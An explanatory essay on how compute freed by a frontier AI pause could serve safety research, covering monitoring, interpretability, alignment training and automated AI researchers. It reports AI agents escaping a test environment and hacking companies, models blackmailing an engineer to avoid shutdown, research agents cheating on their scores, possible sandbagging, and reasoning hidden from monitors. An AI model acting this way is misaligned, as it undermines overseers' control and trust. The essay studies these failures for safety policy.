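# Using compute for AI safety research during a pause without speeding up capabilities

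## What a pause stops and what happens to the chips

A pause on frontier AI is an agreed or imposed halt, or a strong slowdown, in developing AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Its advocates want time to learn how to make such models behave as intended, to improve security and to build up oversight. The specialised chips that AI runs on, most of them in very large data centres, remain when a pause begins. Researchers could use them for a great deal of safety research, which mainly helps make AI systems behave as intended or detect when they do not. They could also use them for capabilities research, which mainly makes the systems more capable, and many experiments contribute to both.

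On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that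 its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Compute and algorithms

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two units. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the calculations in a job, while FLOPS, with a final S, measures speed in operations per second. A cluster of chips running at 10^20 FLOPS would complete 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, if it never stood idle. Regulatory proposals use both numbers as thresholds for closer scrutiny.

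Chips run two kinds of AI workload, training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers, without changing the weights.

More compute is one way to a more capable model. The other is algorithmic progress: better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the relation as a product. "Effective compute", a stand-in for capability, equals training compute times the "compute multipliers" that researchers have found. Suppose a rule freezes every training run at 10^25 FLOP, and methods go on improving fourfold each year:

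| Years into the freeze | Permitted training compute | Multiplier from better methods | Effective compute | Compute needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^25 FLOP | 16 | 1.6 × 10^26 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, then after two years a developer who has obeyed the rule can train a model that would have taken sixteen times the permitted compute at the start. A smaller actor can rebuild the original model with a sixteenth of the compute it first took. The fourfold rate is cautious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates between 4 and 8 times a year for two families of language models, though some of the intervals are very wide, with one running from no gain to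 tenfold. Because a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as efficiency improves, Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to revise any compute threshold regularly, and to adjust it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than its predecessors.

The example treats the two factors as independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some methods deliver their full gains only at large scale, so a developer has to keep adding compute to get them. If that is right, a limit on training compute also holds back some algorithmic progress, and the table overstates the leak. The Rosetta Stone paper assumes instead that gains are the same at every scale, because it lacks the data to test this.

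### Four things to freeze

"Pause" can refer to any of several measures, and they stop different things.

The simplest pause stops training runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in the week after the letter by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote "AI 2027", sets out ideas for American rules. Its stopgap option would require companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. That would prevent frontier training, but engineers would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies could have those models generate training data and store it until the rule ends. A company could also have a customer generate such data and sell it back. The group therefore wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on what customers do with their models.

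A second measure is to freeze the stock of chips through production quotas and export controls. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, which makes the supply easier for governments to control. But existing chips can still train models, and better methods can get more out of the same hardware, as the table above shows.

Research on algorithms is much harder to stop, because it can consist of a person thinking, with no data centre to inspect. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, gives the difficulty of verifiably restricting such research as one reason to doubt that a halt could last for decades. An agreement can still restrict the compute used for experiments, which most new methods need before anyone knows whether they work.

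Finally, a pause could restrict the use of AI systems as researchers. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months ago or earlier. Under that rule, companies would keep training models and accumulating chips, and human researchers would work as before. The rule would have the most effect where AI does most of the research. Enforcing it would require auditors who can look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

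None of the four implies the others. In particular, a halt to training leaves existing models in place, along with enough chips to run very many copies of them.

### AI systems as researchers

Those copies would have mattered little in 2023, but they matter a great deal by late 2026 because AI systems now do a large share of the work of building their successors. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each generation finds improvements faster than the last. Whether this loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how fast the supply of research labour grows relative to the difficulty of finding new ideas.

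The most detailed evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the speedup estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR found no obvious bottleneck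 that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year.

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour, and Cotra's reasoning about this is useful for thinking about a pause. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and training compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Cotra settles on two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two count equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Accounting for the easier ideas having been found first raises the figure to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report for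 themselves.

The same square root applies to the compute side. If researchers, human or artificial, have only a hundredth of their experiment compute, in this model they find new methods at a tenth of the old rate. The model is crude and its exact exponent is unreliable, but it suggests why a pause that controls only chips slows algorithmic progress without stopping it.

Other measurements point in the same direction but differ on how far the automation reaches. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast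 and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the length of task that frontier models can complete doubling every four months, and the update shows some abilities still growing exponentially. But the models' judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to the same article. This is the best reason to think that humans still set the pace, since much of research is choosing what to work on.

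It may not hold for long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast for the AI Futures Project that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They now infer an acceleration from METR's figures. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of that acceleration at less than 4%.

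### What the chips could do, and two questions

A halt to training frees a large amount of compute, and there are broadly four options for it. Companies can sell it to customers as inference, which brings in revenue and makes the halt less costly to accept. They can use it for safety research or to run monitors for other AI systems. They can leave the chips idle. Or the parties to the halt can dismantle the chips or never build them.

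Carlsmith considers the key goal of a halt to be alignment research on actual AI systems, including research by AI systems. On this view, a pause that forbids such work wastes limited time, because governments change, parties withdraw and the halt will probably not last for decades. But Carlsmith says alignment research should stop along with everything else if it has poor prospects within the current kind of AI or is likely to produce breakthroughs in capabilities. How much compute to give to safety work therefore depends partly on how promising the work is and how likely it is to advance capabilities.

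Safety work could advance capabilities while the pause holds, which would raise the multiplier in Cotra's product. The compute reserve is the chips that exist during a pause but may not be used to advance frontier capabilities. If the pause failed, the reserve would raise the other factor in the product, because an actor who returned to racing could use all of it for training and experiments. This potential is called a compute overhang, or "dry tinder" in the recent debate.

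The effects of more chips and better methods multiply. Suppose that during a two-year pause the stock of chips triples every year and methods improve fourfold every year, through spillover or otherwise. If the agreement then collapses, a developer who devotes the same share of its chips to training as before will have nine times the compute and sixteen times the efficiency, or 144 times the effective compute. These rates are invented for illustration, but the agreement could realistically collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

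That essay introduces the proposal at the centre of the current debate, the AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026. The United States and China would bring almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and would go on adding chips. They would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities step by step, then hold it at the level of the best human experts while AI systems of that level work on alignment. For domestic use, the same group proposes that companies devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers, 25% to safety research whose results they publish, and 5% to capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that enforce a ceiling on FLOP or need a licence to run. Others would keep the reserve but put it where a rival could destroy it if the agreement broke down. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Plan S, the "shut it all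 down" alternative to Plan A, would limit the compute itself. Companies can also act alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

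## What safety research would do with large amounts of compute

Proposals to keep the chips running during a pause assume that safety researchers would have good uses for them. The experimental work that needs chips is mostly of five kinds:

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A model's weights and a large body of text | A description of the model's inner workings, or a tool for inspecting them | Inference on the model, training for the tool |
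| Deliberately misaligned test models | An ordinary model and data that teach it a known flaw | A model for trying out detection methods and fixes | Training |
| Alignment training experiments | A model and several rival sets of training data | A comparison of how the resulting models behave | Training, then inference for the tests |
| Monitoring | The outputs, written reasoning or internal states of a running AI system | Warnings and blocked actions | Almost all inference |
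| AI systems as safety researchers | A research problem, a way to score answers, and chips for experiments | New methods, with code and results | Inference for the AI researchers, usually training for their experiments |

### Interpretability and test models

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then often train a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that breaks those numbers down into simpler features. Ideally a person can recognise what each feature stands for, such as a topic or a tone. Once the autoencoder is trained, using it takes only inference.

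The compute needed depends mostly on the size of the model and how many of its layers researchers want to cover. At the small end, *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.91 hours on a single A800 chip to train one tool for a model with a billion parameters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports 250 chip-hours for the whole study, about 240 of which were used to alter groups of features and see how the output changed. The study needed little compute partly because Google DeepMind had already trained the autoencoders.

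That set of tools, Gemma Scope, took far more compute. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. A second version covers every layer and sublayer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and some of its tools span several layers at once, which takes more memory and compute, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025). To make the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. If the same 15% applied to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, its tools would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

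Researchers may not want to do that much of this work, though. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, and now favours research likely to help within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Such research probably takes much less compute than mapping every layer. A long pause would relieve some of the time pressure and might bring the larger projects back.

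Researchers also build models with a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden goal, and call them "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Because the builders know what the flaw is, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it and whether a fix removes it or only hides it. With an ordinary model, a clean result could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the test missed the problem. Adding a flaw through a short period of extra training takes little compute, but the result may differ from a flaw that develops over a long training run. Producing the second kind could require repeating much of the run with different rewards.

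### What alignment training experiments teach

Alignment training changes a model's weights so that it behaves as its developers intend. The hard part is generalisation, because good behaviour in the training examples may not carry over to situations that look different.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure that had surfaced in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It trained many versions on different data and gave them tests with an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. For Sonnet 4, the average results were as follows (a token is a word or part of a word):

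| Additional training data | Tokens | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

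The obvious remedy, in the second row, barely helped. The researchers produced the better responses in the third row by adding instructions about ethics when generating them, then removing those instructions before training. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of scenarios and used a twenty-eighth as much data, even though in them the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

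Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on those tests but did not reduce it on separate, broader audits. A developer who relied on this training would have lost a warning sign while most of the misalignment remained. The model trained on advice conversations did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

The team also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the documents passed 300 million tokens. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and rarely included tool use.

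These are small amounts of data compared with the trillions of tokens developers use to pretrain language models. Researchers use the compute to train many versions of a model and test each one. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale to larger models. Repeating the comparisons on larger models would provide it, and is a plausible use for chips that a pause frees up.

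Seven months after this study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training data generalised much better than others on their tests. Lindsey's remark suggests that developers still cannot count on finding data that generalise well. Experiments can help them do so more reliably, but only if researchers keep some tests entirely separate from the training they are trying to improve.

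### Monitoring and the safety tax

A monitor checks another AI system's work, while the system runs or afterwards. It can be a second language model that reads transcripts, or a much simpler detector attached to the first model's internal states. Monitoring takes more compute as the amount of AI work to check grows. If companies can keep serving customers during a pause, monitors could have to check most of the world's AI activity. Monitors also need testing, and Anthropic's list of 2026 projects includes a collection of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of leading monitors.

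Monitoring is easiest when a model writes down its reasoning before it answers, because a monitor can read this chain of thought. But models are getting better at solving problems without it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Developers could go further and design models that do most of their reasoning in internal states. Since those states can hold more information than a string of words, such models might reach the same capability with less compute. Monitors would then have to interpret the states directly, which is much harder than reading text.

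Requiring readable reasoning could therefore carry a safety tax, the extra compute needed to reach a given capability by a safer method. Suppose a model with hidden reasoning reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP of training, and a model with readable reasoning needs ten times as much, 10^26. A cluster that finishes the first run in a little over a day needs 11 to 12 days for the second. This is a serious handicap in a race. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability fourfold each year, a factor of ten equals about 20 months of progress.

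During a verified pause with a shared ceiling on capability, nobody gains much by reaching the ceiling sooner. The parties can therefore agree to ban hidden reasoning and use the extra 9 × 10^25 FLOP that the safer method requires. If their stock of chips triples every year, about two years of growth would supply this roughly tenfold increase in compute, which is one reason Plan A includes adding chips while slowing algorithmic progress. However, a party that left the agreement could also drop the safer method and immediately become about ten times more compute-efficient.

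The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far smaller or larger. The effect also depends on whether the extra compute is used in training, which happens once for each model, or in inference, which happens for every answer. If readable reasoning took ten times the compute per answer, the same chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers.

### AI systems as safety researchers

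An AI system that does safety research proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. Two projects from 2026 give results and costs.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for a future one in which humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. Compute and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

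When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects its own implementation was at fault. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, they worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

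In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, and for each they picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then competed and shared results. Each attempt at retraining a model had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times the size.

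For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was not quite fair, because the humans had up to eight hours but could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

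The fixes lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to catch a drop of less than about 11 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data within 60 hours. Anthropic reports that the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for plans to have trusted models align their successors, although nobody has tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

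### Does the work need so much compute?

These projects use very little compute by the standards of frontier AI. Chen's agents tried 1,601 methods at half an hour each, or about 800 chip-hours of training. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that is about 10^21 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Testing and the agents' inference add to the total, but projects of this size cannot justify the quarter of a company's compute that the AI Futures Project suggests setting aside for safety. The case for a share that large depends on doing similar work on frontier models and running very large numbers of AI researchers.

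Work on frontier models matters because some failures appear only in capable systems. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, and much of their theory from that time has had little bearing on later models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most current models are fairly well aligned but that he is still very worried about future ones. If the worst problems appear only in models that do not exist yet, researchers could spend a pause solving problems that matter less.

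But existing models have plenty of unsolved problems. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers can also train a series of models of increasing size, all below the ceiling, and measure whether a failure gets worse or a fix stops working as the models grow. That takes a lot of compute but no new frontier model. It would not reveal a failure that begins abruptly above the ceiling, so Plan A raises the ceiling in steps, which means accepting some capabilities progress during the slowdown.

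The case for using large numbers of AI researchers is that alignment might take hundreds or even thousands of years at the speed of human research. Supporters of Plan A hope that many fast AI workers could do much of this work during a single slowdown, so they expect much better outcomes if the rules exempt safety research. Copies of an AI model are cheap compared with people, but they also need compute for experiments. In a simple model of research where labour and experiment compute count equally, 100 times the labour produces only 10 times the output if compute stays the same. A two-year pause would then yield 20 years' worth of progress. Getting 200 years' worth would take 10,000 times the labour, or 100 times as much of both labour and compute.

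If that is even roughly right, the hope of compressing centuries of research into a much shorter time is the best argument for a large compute reserve. The argument is weaker for problems with slow feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. More chips allow more runs at once, but they do not make each run much shorter.

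Others doubt that people could trust what the AI workers produce. Chen's agents had objective tests to meet, but much of alignment research has none. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors through. An AI system with bad intentions could also deliberately do poor work on problems without objective tests, a possibility that Anthropic has begun to study. Even on tasks with objective scores, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these were harmless re-runs in the hope of a lucky score, and the agents usually gave themselves away in their written reasoning, though future models may not.

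A sensible response is to give AI workers the problems where progress can be measured and leave the rest to people. Wen and colleagues found that checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with ideas would have. They also think that a general solution to supervising stronger models would let AI workers take on problems without objective scores. But with this division of labour, progress depends on how quickly people can design good tests. METR found that AI models are still poor at designing them, so compute does little to relieve this bottleneck for now.

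Finally, some researchers think that the work that matters needs hardly any compute. They argue that if current methods cannot produce a safe AI system far more capable than humans, the field needs new theory, which a few people can work on with a whiteboard. On this view, large data centres mostly help the people making the problem worse, so the world should have fewer of them. The record of theoretical work counts against this view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of this work in the 2010s, later concluded that its main research programme had largely failed. Without experiments, theorists can also go wrong for years before they notice.

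One small institute's failure is limited evidence about what many more people could do in a pause of ten or twenty years. AI systems could also help with theory, though they would need chips for inference. The underlying disagreement is whether anyone can make the current kind of AI safe. People who think it is possible can justify using a great deal of compute for experiments on real models, while those who think it is hopeless have little reason to keep a large reserve of compute.

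## How safety research advances capabilities

Spillover, meaning capability progress that results from safety work, matters more during a pause. Under the split that the AI Futures Project suggests for a slowdown, safety research would have five times as much compute as capabilities research, so its accidental contribution to capabilities could match the deliberate contribution of capabilities research. This weakens one argument for not worrying about spillover, made in the 2023 online discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which was that safety researchers should contribute little to capabilities because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed anything up.

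### Learning from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to give AI systems complex goals without writing them as a formula. People compared pairs of short clips of a system playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and the system learned from their choices. It needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and people could teach it new behaviours in about an hour.

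OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

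The contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. When a task required sticking to a given text, the new model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the large version took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

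These gains were in both safety and usefulness, because the contractors' rankings rewarded both. The model improved mainly at doing what people asked, even when they asked for something bad. When told to write toxic text, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Its scores on several standard language tests fell at first, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in.

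ChatGPT, released in late 2022, used RLHF and started a rush of investment. Participants in the 2023 discussion mainly disagreed about how much of this to blame on safety research. One estimated that ChatGPT attracted about $10 billion of extra investment and credited most of it to RLHF. This participant cited Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, as evidence that the substitutes were much worse. Another replied that the free and convenient chat interface mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of total AI investment if that total was $200 billion to $500 billion. The second participant guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The first thought that each extra dollar sped up progress perhaps three to five times as much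 as the average dollar spent on AI.

Part of the dispute was whether others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. If so, the alignment team only made the capability gains arrive sooner. This defence is weaker during a pause, because the people who would otherwise have made the same discovery are not allowed to look for it.

### Data, code and AI researchers

RLHF spread as a finding that any developer could copy. Spillover can also come from what researchers build along the way.

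Experiments leave trained models and data behind. Suppose a safety team wants to study how an AI agent might hide sabotage in a long software project. The agent has to be able to finish such projects, so the team writes several thousand practice tasks and trains it on them. Developers can then use those tasks to train any other model to write software.

Code and infrastructure are at least as easy to reuse. If an engineer makes a monitor run a quarter faster, the same change will often speed up responses to customers or the generation of training data. Tools that schedule thousands of small training runs for safety experiments can also schedule them for capabilities research.

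AI systems that do research are the most flexible product of safety research. Someone could redirect the agents in the alignment experiments described above by changing the score they try to improve, for example from the rate of deceptive answers to accuracy on programming problems. The agents might even do better at capabilities research. A contributor to the debate over *Can we safely automate alignment research* worries that it is inherently easier to automate, which is plausible because its results are usually easier to measure. Unlike the other kinds of spillover, which can happen while everyone obeys the agreement, reassigning the agents would mean breaking or leaving it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is about that danger.

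### The spillover rate

The spillover rate, s, is the capability progress from one unit of safety compute divided by the capability progress from one unit of capabilities compute. If s is 0, safety work contributes nothing to capabilities. If s is 1, it contributes as much as capabilities research would with the same chips. With C units of compute for capabilities and S units for safety, capabilities advance as if they had

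C + s × S

units to themselves. The AI Futures Project's model gives 5% of a company's compute to capabilities and 25% to safety, and assumes that the safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. This implies that s = 0.2, which is an assumption and not a measurement. The table shows how much depends on it. In the last column, the pace rises with the square root of compute, as in the simple model used earlier.

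| Spillover rate s | Equivalent share for capabilities | Pace of capabilities research, compared with no spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 30% | 2.4 times |

A regulator could not avoid this arithmetic by allowing only safety research, even with a perfect boundary between safety and capabilities research. RLHF would have been on the permitted side of any reasonable boundary, and it also advanced capabilities. To predict how fast capabilities will grow, the regulator could use an estimate of s, which does not require a perfect boundary. Suppose a tenth of the compute labelled as safety really goes to capabilities research, with a rate of 1, and the rest has a rate of 0.1. The average is 0.19, and the regulator can plan around that number without finding out which projects were mislabelled.

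The estimate of s then determines how much compute safety research can use. If the regulator will tolerate the equivalent of 10% of compute going to capabilities and has already openly allowed 5%, safety research can have 25% at s = 0.2, but only 10% at s = 0.5. If s is unknown, the cautious assumption is s = 1, which leaves 5%. By similar reasoning, the AI Futures Project would also start with a safety share of about 5%, which would be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the share once the arrangement seems to work.

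The group suggests that auditors measure s by estimating what a company would gain from applying insights from its safety work to its frontier models. An auditor could add a new method to a standard training recipe and measure how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. If a year of safety projects cut the compute needed by 2%, and capabilities projects using the same amount of compute cut it by 10%, s would be 0.2.

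Tests and audits can miss spillover from safety research to capabilities. Some methods are useful only at large scale, so a small-scale test would miss their effect. Others take years to show their value, as RLHF did. The average spillover rate may also depend on a few projects. If 99 projects have no spillover and one has a rate of 20, the average is 0.2, but an auditor who checks ten of the 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing the one that has spillover.

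The result also depends on what counts as capability. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more for helpfulness than making the model a hundred times larger, which would put s far above 1. On the standard tests where scores fell, s would be below zero. For a pause, the most relevant measure is probably how much a method helps AI systems do AI research, because that ability could set off an intelligence explosion.

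### What safety benchmarks measure

Spillover would be easier to control if safety were clearly distinct from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks are distinct from capability benchmarks. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single number, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then correlated the models' ranking by this number with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

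| What the test is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answering expert questions, for research on supervising stronger AI | 78% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

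Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the tests in the first three rows are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

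They also found that intuition is a poor guide to which safety tests correlate with capability. People give similar reasons for studying jailbreaks and for studying text altered to fool a model, yet all the jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability, while some of the altered-text tests correlated strongly with it. The choice of metric also matters. For calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, one common metric had a 96% correlation with accuracy and another had a 20% correlation.

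Later studies support the main finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it also refuses harmless ones, measured something distinct. In one popular bias test, a model reads that Maria and John go to the gym and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

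The connection is weaker for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues compared the behaviour of up to 22 models with their scores on two knowledge tests. Models with higher scores completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (0.44). The second correlation fell to 0.16 with 40 models, but the data are too noisy to show whether the change is real. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores still differed in safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater general capability alone would predict.

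These results bear on s only indirectly, because Ren and colleagues measured whether capable models look safer, while s depends on whether safety research makes models more capable. A monitor that works better when it runs on a smarter model may still do nothing to make models smarter. The benchmarks matter mainly through incentives, since a team judged by a test that tracks capability can succeed by improving capability. The results also count against the strongest version of the worry, Decker's claim in *AI Alignment is the Default* that alignment research is "simply capabilities research, patching particular bugs in the system". If that were generally true, it would be hard to explain why greater capability so often leaves safety unchanged or makes it worse.

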